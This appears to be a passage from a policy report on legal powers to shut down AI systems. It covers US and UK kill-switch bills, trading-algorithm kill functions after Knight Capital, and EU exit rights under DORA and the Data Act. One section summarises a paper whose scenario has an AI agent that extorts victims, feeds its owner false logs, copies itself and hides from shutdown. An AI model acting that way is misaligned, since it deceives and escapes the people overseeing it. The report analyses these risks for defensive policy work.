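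The bill may not cover the breach that prompted it, because it covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released.

Once DHS issues an order, the company must carry it out, preserve the model and its operating records, and confirm that it has complied. DHS must then verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical data. This improves on the EU AI Act, which does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but asking does not pause the order, and the request fails if DHS does not answer within five days. The company also has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Penalties reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million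 a day for violating the emergency provisions.

The bill gives operators much less. The company must notify them of the order and its likely effect on them "to the extent practicable", but this notice comes after the order, possibly after the service has stopped. Only the company can appeal, even if a utility is losing pressure in its pipes. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for returning the model to service.

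When DHS writes the rules on shutdown capability, it must consider requiring the ability to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. This is the provision closest to Montana's original duty. DHS must also consider the risk that an intervention could disrupt critical infrastructure. It could consider both and still adopt rules that require no backup, so Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* correctly says only that developers "could" have to move dependent services.

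Even a binding backup rule would have limits. A developer can keep last year's model ready, which would help if a recent update caused the trouble, but it cannot train the utility's night crew or reinstall the control panel the utility scrapped. Those tasks are the operator's responsibility, and this bill places no duties on operators as such.

On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January.

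### Other bills before Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch. AI companies would decide whether to use it. On 16 September Kennedy sought unanimous consent to fast-track the bill, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A House bill of the same name followed on 24 September.

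The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is mainly about audits, transparency and incident reports. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development during an "imminent catastrophic risk". In September it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

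As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing certain new obligations on AI developers, although Trahan has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the draft the bill came from would override state rules on how companies build models but not on how people use them. If the final law keeps that distinction, a state could still pass Montana's original requirement, because it concerns how a utility uses AI.

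The Stop Rogue AI Act would be more useful to operators because it would direct NIST to write standards for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and letting people grant or revoke their access. An operator could use these standards to disconnect a single agent without waiting for the developer, but they would not cover how to continue operations afterwards.

Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, found little progress towards passing any of these measures by 19 November. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, but President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if that happened.

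### The UK amendment

In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled new clause 12 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with eleven other MPs from several parties as sponsors. The clause would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) contains the full text. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the campaign group's work with Sobel on the clause.

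Under the UK bill, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important computer network, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. A risk of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure would qualify, so the minister could act before the disruption happened. The US bill requires an incident first, although some of the incidents it covers involve no harm.

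The clause covers AI made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to operators of essential services, so it could include a model that serves only a few water companies. It does not require the minister to warn those companies or check whether they can manage without the model, so a shutdown meant to protect essential services could interrupt some of them.

Sobel's clause covers the practical side of a shutdown in more detail than the American bills. The regulations would have to set requirements for equipment, secure channels for receiving orders and regular emergency exercises. They would also have to cover what a data centre does before resuming operations, including reporting the incident and taking steps to prevent another. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order. If officials stepped in to enforce the rules themselves, the affected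 company could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

The emergency exercises would test whether an order reaches the data centre and takes effect. A water company could join an exercise by running its pumps by hand for an afternoon, but the clause does not require that.

The government had not endorsed the proposal when Computer Weekly reported on it in *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the House of Commons debated the clause with more than a dozen others on 16 June 2026. By late August the bill had moved to the House of Lords, according to the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). A separate part of the bill lets the government give directions for national security. Ministers might be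 able to use that power against an AI system, but it would not include the equipment and exercises in Sobel's proposal.

### Arguments over a public shutdown power

Supporters first point to a gap in existing law. Large AI companies have agreed to show some models to US agencies, but the BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that no rule requires them to keep a way of shutting those models off. Ted Lieu's office also complains in the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to stop two Anthropic models earlier that summer. A dedicated law would at least define the grounds for a shutdown order and how to challenge it.

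Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate is misdirected. He told NBC News that AI systems have not reached the point of seizing computers and resisting shutdown, and he would rather require monitoring. If he is right that developers can already switch their models off, a law requiring them to keep that ability would demand little more of them. His objection also does not address the problem of a utility that can easily switch off its AI but would struggle to operate without it.

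In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, doubts that a government could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He also expects companies to do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, and fears that American developers would fall behind Chinese ones. The prediction about safety is speculative, but the point about speed is hard to dismiss, because an order that requires a formal determination and consultation with two other officials will seldom come before a grid fails.

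Thierer also warns that officials could abuse the power. *Reason* cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because critics thought it would create a single point of failure. The same concern applies to infrastructure because, if hundreds of utilities use one model, a mistaken or forged order could disconnect all of them. Sobel's secure channels would reduce the risk of forgery but not of a mistake.

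The most immediate danger for operators is that a justified order cuts off a model they need. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that suddenly losing a model could disrupt work overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models. They advise operators to list the models inside their critical processes, prepare a fallback and avoid relying on one provider. A small utility may struggle to pay for all of this, which is an argument for pairing any shutdown power with help for operators.

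This danger does not settle the argument against a shutdown power, because a technical fault or a provider's decision can also make a model unavailable, and an operator needs a fallback in every case. Many organisations seem unprepared even to stop their own systems. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The figure is only a rough guide to infrastructure, because the survey covered organisations in general and Kiteworks sells security products.

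### Cutting the electricity

If every software switch fails, officials might try to cut the power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper published on 28 October, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly within the law. The paper ranks cutting the power last of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

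| Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or operator | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it from the network voluntarily and revoke its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The company is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time |
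| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and data centre companies | Officials must reach many firms, and one missed connection is enough |
| Cut off grid electricity | Power company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The paper's main example is an AI agent that a mid-sized firm has adapted for cyber operations and runs in rented data centre space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds its owner false logs. The original developer licensed the underlying model but cannot control the adapted copy.

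The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help much here. The mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from the agent, and an order to the developer would not reach the firm's rented machines. Officials would have to find the right building and persuade or compel somebody to act. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic way to compel a shutdown, with disconnection from the grid as a weak backstop.

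The building may be hard to find because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many smaller sites could host it. It may also have backup power. The paper cites two recent events in which data centres kept running on their own supply after losing their grid connection. In that situation, an order to the power company would leave the AI running until officials also got the backup supply turned off. If the agent can copy itself elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

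Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to stop it. This criticism applies to much of the American debate, though H.R. 9917 requires developers to maintain working controls. Sobel's clause goes further by requiring equipment and exercises at the data centre.

The paper is about AI that has escaped human control. It treats ordinary system failure separately because officials can order an owner to act in those cases. Most faults in a pump controller would be ordinary failures. The utility would know where the controller was and could disconnect it from the valves without a court order, provided it had kept a crew able to run the pumps.

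## Trading algorithms: Knight Capital and the required kill function

Financial regulators already require trading firms to keep control of their automated systems, and these rules are more detailed than the AI Act's requirement for a stop function. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lacked that control on 1 August 2012, when one of its programs sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes and the firm lost more than $460 million. The program followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. Knight ran and maintained the program itself, so it needed nobody else's consent to switch it off.

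### The morning of 1 August 2012

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Knight's order router, SMARS. The router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues.

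SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 the firm wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician failed to update one of the eight servers.

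The SEC does not give a time for each step within the 45 minutes, so the end time in the table is an estimate based on the market's opening.

| New York time | What happened | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician installs the new code in stages and misses the eighth server | A second technician's check, which Knight did not require |
| About 8:01 | An internal system starts emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled"; it sends 97 emails before the market opens | Someone reading the emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts |
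| 9:30 | The market opens; seven servers work correctly and the eighth sends child orders without counting | An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Staff search for the fault while SMARS keeps trading, and one attempted remedy spreads the fault | A procedure for disconnecting SMARS |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops sending the orders | |

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of almost 19,000 trades per order, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended holdings in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it held.

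Knight's $460 million loss averages about $10.2 million for each of the 45 minutes, but the final amount depended on what the unwanted positions were worth when Knight got rid of them. The positions grew by about $148 million a minute, counting purchases and sales together.

Knight's systems held enough information to reveal the problem. One part of its order system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to SMARS. Senior staff saw positions piling up in an account with a $2 million limit. At that morning's average pace, Knight built up $2 million of positions in about a second. The limit did not block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it or raise an alarm when trading exceeded it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. One trading group at Knight had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss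 limits, so the firm already knew how to build such a control.

### Why the first remedy made it worse

While SMARS was still trading, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. The fault was in the old code, though going back to an earlier version is a natural response when trouble starts on the day of an update. Customers' orders kept arriving with the flag set, and without the new code the seven servers treated the flag as an instruction to run Power Peg, as the eighth already did.

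Reverting to an earlier version works only if the diagnosis is right, while disconnecting the system works regardless, provided that the process can tolerate a stop. If Knight had first disconnected SMARS from the market, its technicians could have tested a wrong theory without causing any more trades.

The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The firm lacked what Perez calls an epistemic trigger. Staff could see that something was wrong, but no rule required them to disconnect the system before investigating.

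Knight had also missed an earlier chance to write such a rule. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the real market, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

### The US market access rule

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of failure. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, six months after a "flash crash" in which prices fell more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered. Firms had to comply with parts of the rule from July 2011 and with the rest by the end of November 2011.

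The rule works mainly by blocking orders before they reach the market. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would breach a preset credit or capital limit, have an erroneous price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Knight averaged about 89,000 trades a minute during its failure, compared with 60,000 orders a minute in the example.

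The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these controls, though it may assign some to another registered broker better placed to apply them. Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade under the brokers' identities without any checks, relying on the customers' assurances that they had their own controls. These brokers were legally responsible for trades they might not see and could not stop.

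The rule requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year and its chief executive to certify them, but it does not prescribe a kill switch or particular software tests. Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but its first assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" for complying, but did not certify that the controls complied.

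The SEC nevertheless faulted Knight under the rule's general duty to manage risk, citing its untested old code, unchecked installation and lack of emergency instructions. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the rule. The general duty let the SEC punish Knight afterwards for having no stop procedure, but it had not led Knight to write one.

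### The EU kill function

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm that uses algorithmic trading to be able, in an emergency, to "immediately" cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to. This "kill functionality" must cover orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also know which algorithm and which person or desk is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one program's orders without cancelling the rest.

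The law does not define "immediately" as a number of seconds. In *Kill functionality*, an answer to a question about the rule, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) (2017) explained that a firm may use several switches and procedures instead of one button connected to every system. A single decision must still be able to withdraw all the firm's orders, or any subset of them, at once.

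Cancelling waiting orders under Article 12 would have done little for Knight on its own, because SMARS kept producing new ones. Article 15 fits the failure better because it requires limits on the price, value and number of orders, and a counter that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions. The system then stays off until a designated member of staff switches it back on, a step that the EU AI Act does not specify.

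Firms must also have both the trader in charge and an independent risk team watch their algorithms in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of a relevant event. Compliance staff must at all times either have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does.

The testing rules cover several of Knight's mistakes. A firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market before using it or substantially updating it, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its use. The firm must also review any material change to the live system before making it. Each year it must test its continuity plans and check that its systems and emergency controls, including the kill function, can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

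| | US market access rule | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm must stop | Orders that breach financial limits, appear erroneous or break other trading rules | Orders outside set limits, plus any or all unexecuted orders in an emergency |
| Who must do it | The broker with access to the market | The investment firm |
| How fast | Before the order enters the market | Before entry for limits; "immediately" for cancellation |
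| Testing | Annual review and certification; no prescribed software tests | Tests before use and after substantial changes; annual stress and continuity tests |

Trading venues have a second kill function. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because it cannot delete them itself. The venue can also cancel orders if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the market operator or a public authority suspends trading. A public authority can therefore trigger a stop without operating the firm's equipment.

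### What a stop leaves behind

A trading firm is easier to stop than a waterworks because it can cancel orders that nobody has accepted, and other firms keep trading. Knight's SMARS system handled about 1 per cent or more of trading in US-listed shares. If it had been shut down, its customers would have needed another route to the market, but other investors could still have traded. An abrupt halt is also less dangerous at a trading firm than in a chemical plant, where some processes must shut down in stages.

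The comparison holds only when a single firm stops trading. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes algorithmic traders as a major source of liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers. If many of them withdrew at once, the remaining traders might struggle to buy or sell at a reasonable price. EU law therefore requires a firm to be able to shut down its algorithm without creating disorderly trading. ESMA likewise recommends gradual shutdown procedures where a single button controls a whole system, although these may be hard to reconcile with an immediate stop.

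Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions after SMARS stopped, and it had sold shares without first making the legally required arrangements to borrow them. The losses also left it with less capital than the rules for brokers require. Other traders had traded at prices that Knight distorted, some gaining and others losing. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

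Stopping an algorithm can increase a firm's risk. Suppose an algorithm buys $50 million of shares and is about to sell a matching contract that would protect the firm if prices fell. If the firm cancels all its orders at that moment, it is left holding the shares without the protection. A firm with no open orders is therefore not necessarily safe. Someone still has to decide which positions to keep and close the rest, perhaps by hand.

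Article 14 of Regulation 2017/589 requires trading firms to have "alternative arrangements" as a fallback for managing outstanding orders and positions, along with staff training and a policy on using the kill function. The US market access rule has no equivalent provision.

### Trading with AI

Regulators now have to apply these controls to systems that learn. In October 2026 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, warned that AI had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse, according to Investment Week's *Risks put on ‘steroids’ by unprecedented pace of tech and AI development* (2026).

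Some firms still have trouble with the older requirements. The FCA's 2025 review covered a sample of firms that trade with their own money. *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, lists incomplete documentation, unclear ownership of controls and inconsistent testing records among the weaknesses. Knight's records had also been incomplete, and its staff had to correct them before they could evaluate the controls. The FCA's findings are a reason not to assume that every firm with a written kill procedure could carry it out, though they don't show how often a kill function would fail.

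ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* set out in February 2026 how national regulators should apply the existing rules. It recommends checking the combined size of child orders against the parent order to prevent an algorithm from getting stuck in a loop. Power Peg lost a similar check in 2005. ESMA also expects "hard blocks" that a trader cannot override alone or avoid by splitting up a rejected order.

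The briefing describes firms that use AI to generate trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human involved. When firms set their limits, ESMA wants them to consider the full range of signals the AI might produce. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. If a firm retrains its model every night, each version could pass its nightly check, but after a year the firm could be running a very different system from the one it approved.

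A limit on order size or price can stop an AI even if nobody understands its reasoning, because the limit applies only to the order. It is less useful against a poor strategy whose individual orders all look normal. To stop such a strategy, the firm needs limits on its total positions and losses, and staff who are willing to stop a system that has broken no rule.

ESMA's firmest position on outside suppliers is that a trading firm should have an "unconditional capacity to monitor, suspend, or terminate" outsourced algorithmic trading without the supplier's consent or help. This states the operator's right to stop a system more strongly than the AI Act does, though it appears only in guidance. The Act adds little here because, as ESMA notes, its high-risk list does not currently include AI-based trading. Separate rules give banks the right to leave a supplier altogether.

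In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the question of whether markets need kill switches that limit or stop all trading (Breeden, 2026). She cited evidence that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. If many AI agents reacted to the same event in the same way, they could amplify a fall in prices even if each firm's own controls were working. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to study this herding, and Breeden said the work could explore the need for market-wide switches.

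She also considers it unrealistic for a human to be involved in every action an AI agent takes. At Knight's rate of trading, a person would have had less than a thousandth of a second to approve each trade. People can set the limits in advance and decide when trading resumes, but software has to enforce those limits.

Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, and that both agreed in April to take steps. A switch that stopped the whole market would need more preparation than one that stopped a single firm's trading, because no other traders would remain to take over. An investor who needed to sell shares to meet a payment that day would have to find the money elsewhere or wait for the market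 to reopen.

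## Exit rights in contracts: EU rules for banks and cloud customers

A bank may need most of a year to move its fraud checks to another supplier. Two EU laws cover this kind of exit, largely by dictating what contracts must contain. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to be able to leave a technology supplier without disrupting their business. The Data Act gives cloud customers in every sector, including water and power companies, a right to switch providers with no more than two months' notice.

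Suppose a bank uses an AI model, run on the provider's servers, to score every card payment for signs of fraud. The bank's software blocks any payment with a high score. The bank still has its old fraud filter, a set of fixed rules, but it catches far less fraud.

### Terms for leaving a provider

Termination for cause lets a customer end a contract after a specified event, such as a breach or the provider's insolvency. Termination for convenience lets the customer end it for any reason, usually after a notice period. Termination for cause is hard to use when an AI model is slowly getting worse. Unless the contract sets a measurable target, such as the share of known fraud the model must catch, the provider can deny that it has breached the contract. Termination for convenience avoids that dispute, but if the clause is mutual, the provider can also end the contract for any reason.

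| Contract term | What it secures for the bank | What it cannot secure |
|---|---|---|
| Termination for cause | A way out after a breach or another agreed event | Evidence that the model has got worse |
| Termination for convenience | A way out without proving fault | A successor that is ready to take over |
| Transition assistance | Continued service and help with the move for a set time | Help from a provider that has collapsed |
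| Step-in rights | Temporary control of a service that the provider fails to run | Control of servers that other customers share |
| Source code or model escrow | A copy of the software or model after an agreed event | The machines and engineers to run it |
| Data return | Payment records and the model's past scores | The model itself |
| Limits on suspension | A warning and time to fix a problem before a cut-off | Service during an outage or a legal ban |

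Step-in rights make most sense for a service such as a call centre, where the customer can send in its own managers. A provider is unlikely to let one customer take over servers that run a model for thousands of others. The bank could more plausibly negotiate step-in rights over the software that connects its payment system to the model, or over a copy of the model on dedicated machines.

In an escrow arrangement, an independent agent keeps a copy of the software and releases it to the customer if, for example, the provider goes bankrupt. For an AI model, the deposit must also include the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and the software that runs them. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory just to load, while a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors has 640 gigabytes. A bank could use the deposit only if it had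 enough machines and engineers who know how to run the model on them.

The deposit also goes out of date each time the provider updates the live model. Many developers would refuse to deposit their weights, since these are among their most valuable assets. A bank that builds on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, can keep its own copy from the start, but it still needs the machines to run it.

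Getting its data back helps the bank mainly with testing a replacement model. The bank can run the replacement on past payments and compare its scores with the previous model's. If the provider trained the previous model further on the bank's data, however, the results of that training stay in the provider's weights.

Providers' standard terms commonly let them suspend an account over unpaid bills, security threats or prohibited uses. A bank can negotiate for written warning, time to correct the problem and continued service during a billing dispute. But these clauses cannot require a provider to supply a service that a court or government has forbidden.

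### What DORA requires of banks

DORA regulates contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services, a term broad enough to include a hosted AI model. According to the text on EUR-Lex, Article 28 requires a financial firm to ensure that it can terminate such a contract in four situations:

- the provider significantly breaches the law or the contract;
- the firm's monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter the service's performance, including material changes to the arrangement or to the provider's situation;
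- the provider has demonstrable weaknesses in managing ICT risk, particularly in protecting data;
- the contract prevents the financial regulator from supervising the firm effectively.

Monitoring is probably the most useful ground for an AI customer. If the provider swaps the fraud model for a cheaper one and the scores shift, the bank can point to a material change without proving a breach. None of the four grounds lets the bank leave just because it has found a better model. The duty to include these terms in the contract falls on the bank, which has to get the provider to accept them. A small bank has little bargaining power against a global cloud company, though the company will get the same request from all its financial customers in the EU.

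A bank also needs an exit strategy for services that support a "critical or important function". It must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory obligations or harming the service its clients receive. It must identify alternatives and plan how to transfer the service and data to another provider or to its own staff. It must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. How much testing is sufficient depends partly on the firm's size and risk. For financial firms, these duties cover much of what the AI Act omits on continuity.

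A supplementary regulation requires an exit plan for each contract, and Springlex's *Article 10 Exit from and termination of the contractual arrangements* reproduces the wording. The plan must be realistic and feasible, take account of unexpected termination, and have a schedule compatible with the contract's exit terms. A bank that needs nine months to replace its fraud model, under a contract that guarantees only three, would already fall short of this requirement. The background report on the regulation, reposted by regalert.today, gives the example of a service that sanctions have made unavailable.

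Article 30 of DORA requires every ICT contract to set termination rights and minimum notice periods, and to provide for the return of data in an easily accessible format when the contract ends or the provider fails. Contracts for critical or important functions must also establish a "mandatory adequate transition period", during which the provider continues the service while the bank moves elsewhere. DORA does not specify the length of this period in months, but it must allow a move "consistent with the complexity of the service provided".

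If the model is hosted, the bank's contract should specify which version the provider will keep running during the transition. A promise to continue "the service" might let the provider switch to a newer model partway through. The bank's engineers would then have to check that model while still validating the replacement system.

Before signing, the bank must consider whether it could easily replace the provider and whether the contract would make it more dependent on the same provider or closely connected ones. It must also weigh the risks of subcontracting. These duties give the bank a reason to check whether two fraud tools from different sellers run on the same underlying model.

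### Supervision of critical providers

DORA also places providers under direct supervision if the EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly designate them as critical. The authorities consider how many important institutions rely on a provider, directly or through subcontractors, and how hard the provider would be to replace. They designated 19 providers in 2025, according to Finance Magnates' *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*. IBM's *One year into DORA application* lists IBM, Accenture, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among them.

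One of the three authorities leads supervision of each provider. It can examine how the provider manages risk and make recommendations, but each bank remains responsible for its own continuity, as Libnanews' *Banks* points out. If a provider does not address the risks, Article 42 lets national regulators, as a last resort, require banks to suspend or end their use of the service. In effect, regulators can stop a system through its customers. They must give the banks time to carry out their exit plans, but many banks might try to move to the same few competitors at once.

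### Evidence on exit plans

Supervisors have published more about weak preparation than about how exit plans perform when banks use them. In its 2026 review of 108 large banks, the European Central Bank (ECB) found that 92 per cent had deficiencies in cybersecurity, third-party risk management and ICT controls (Bentzien, *EZB*, 2026). Nearly three-quarters of banks received poor supervisory scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). The 92 per cent figure combines several kinds of weakness, so it may include banks with sound exit plans but poor network security.

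Older figures deal more directly with contracts. In February 2024 the ECB reported that more than 10 per cent of contracts for critical functions did not comply with the rules then in force. Banks had not audited 60 per cent of those non-compliant contracts in the previous three years. A year later the ECB found that nearly all the banks had cloud contracts for critical functions and their average spending on cloud services had grown by 13.5 per cent.

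Estimates of how many suppliers banks could replace vary widely. Finextra's *ECB warns banks on outsourcing risks* reports that for about 20 per cent of critical contracts, banks could not bring the work back in-house, and for about 5 per cent they could not find a substitute, such as another provider. Arthur Cox's *A practitioners guide to IT outsourcing* cites an analysis of outsourcing registers in which about 82 per cent of critical or important arrangements were difficult or impossible to substitute. Of those, 95 per cent were also difficult or impossible to bring in-house, or roughly 78 per cent of the total. The two analyses may cover different firms, but much of the gap probably arises because the second counts difficult substitutions as well as impossible ones. If the old service ends after three months, a difficult replacement that takes nine months can be as harmful as an impossible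 one.

There is less evidence on testing. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 39 per cent of institutions had no exit strategy for critical providers and only 12 per cent assessed scenarios in which a provider fails. Deloitte sells advice on these rules, which is a reason for some caution about the figures, but they are consistent with supervisors' concerns. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) describes recurring gaps in third-party risk management and heavy dependence on a few providers. The ECB planned to examine closely how selected banks would cope if a major cloud provider was disrupted.

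By February 2026, supervisors were asking banks what they would do if a cloud provider or data centre became unavailable at short notice, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *ECB steps up scrutiny of European banks’ AI industry exposure*. The ECB's priorities for 2027–29, published in November 2026, again include a review of cloud dependence. Libnanews reports that the review will focus on whether banks can maintain or restore critical functions if a supplier stops providing them, which is a better test of an exit plan than checking that one exists.

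The European Banking Authority also warned in its autumn 2026 risk report that AI could increase banks' dependence on external providers and that a failure at a shared provider could spread across several banks, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026).

### Switching under the Data Act

The Data Act places its main switching duties on providers, and these have applied since 12 September 2025, as Kennedys' *From hitch to switch* explains. A customer may move to another provider of the same type of service, or to its own computers, after a notice period of no more than two months. Mondaq's *The EU Data Act* describes this as a right to terminate for convenience, even when the customer has agreed to a fixed term. A bank can therefore use it to leave for a better model, which is not one of DORA's four grounds for termination.

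Once the notice period ends, a transition period of up to 30 days begins. The contract stays in force, and the provider must give reasonable assistance and continue the service, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*. If the switch is not technically feasible in 30 days, the provider must notify the customer within 14 working days of the switching request, justify the delay and propose a transition period of up to seven months.

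The customer may also extend the transition once, for a period it "considers more appropriate for its own purposes", according to the text DATUREX reproduces. The clause sets no maximum and does not require the customer to show that a faster move is impossible. This is probably the Act's most valuable provision for an operator that needs a long time to test a successor, although a provider might well contest an extension of several years.

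After the transition, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data before the provider erases it. The law firm Garrigues warns that this erasure needs care when the service hosts a high-risk AI system, because the AI Act also applies. The Act requires operators to keep certain logs, so a customer should export them before the provider erases them.

From 12 January 2027, cloud providers generally may not charge for switching or extracting data. Leaving can still be expensive. Deloitte Legal notes that a contract may impose proportionate penalties for early termination, and a customer that tests a replacement service during the transition has to pay for both services at once.

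The switching rules do not mention AI models. They cover "data processing services", and Goodwin's *Navigating the EU Data Act* (2025) includes software as a service and infrastructure services within the Act's scope. A model that many customers use over the internet on shared computing power appears to qualify. Garrigues, in discussing high-risk AI in the cloud, also assumes that the switching rules can apply. An AI controller installed on a waterworks' own computers would normally fall outside them.

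Article 31 already exempts custom-built services from some duties, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a broader exemption for many custom-made services under contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. This proposal was separate from the AI omnibus that became law in July 2026. The broader exemption could cover a pump controller that a provider hosts but has largely rebuilt for one utility, and the utility might find such a controller especially hard to replace.

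The Act also limits what a departing customer can take. Taylor Wessing describes the transferable "digital assets" as essentially content and intellectual property that the customer uploaded. Loyens & Loeff explains that providers may withhold data on the internal functioning of their services if sharing it would expose trade secrets, as long as withholding it does not impede or delay the switch. The bank could take its payment records, its instructions to the model and probably the scores. It is unlikely to receive the model's weights, even if the model was trained further on the bank's own data.

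### A nine-month validation

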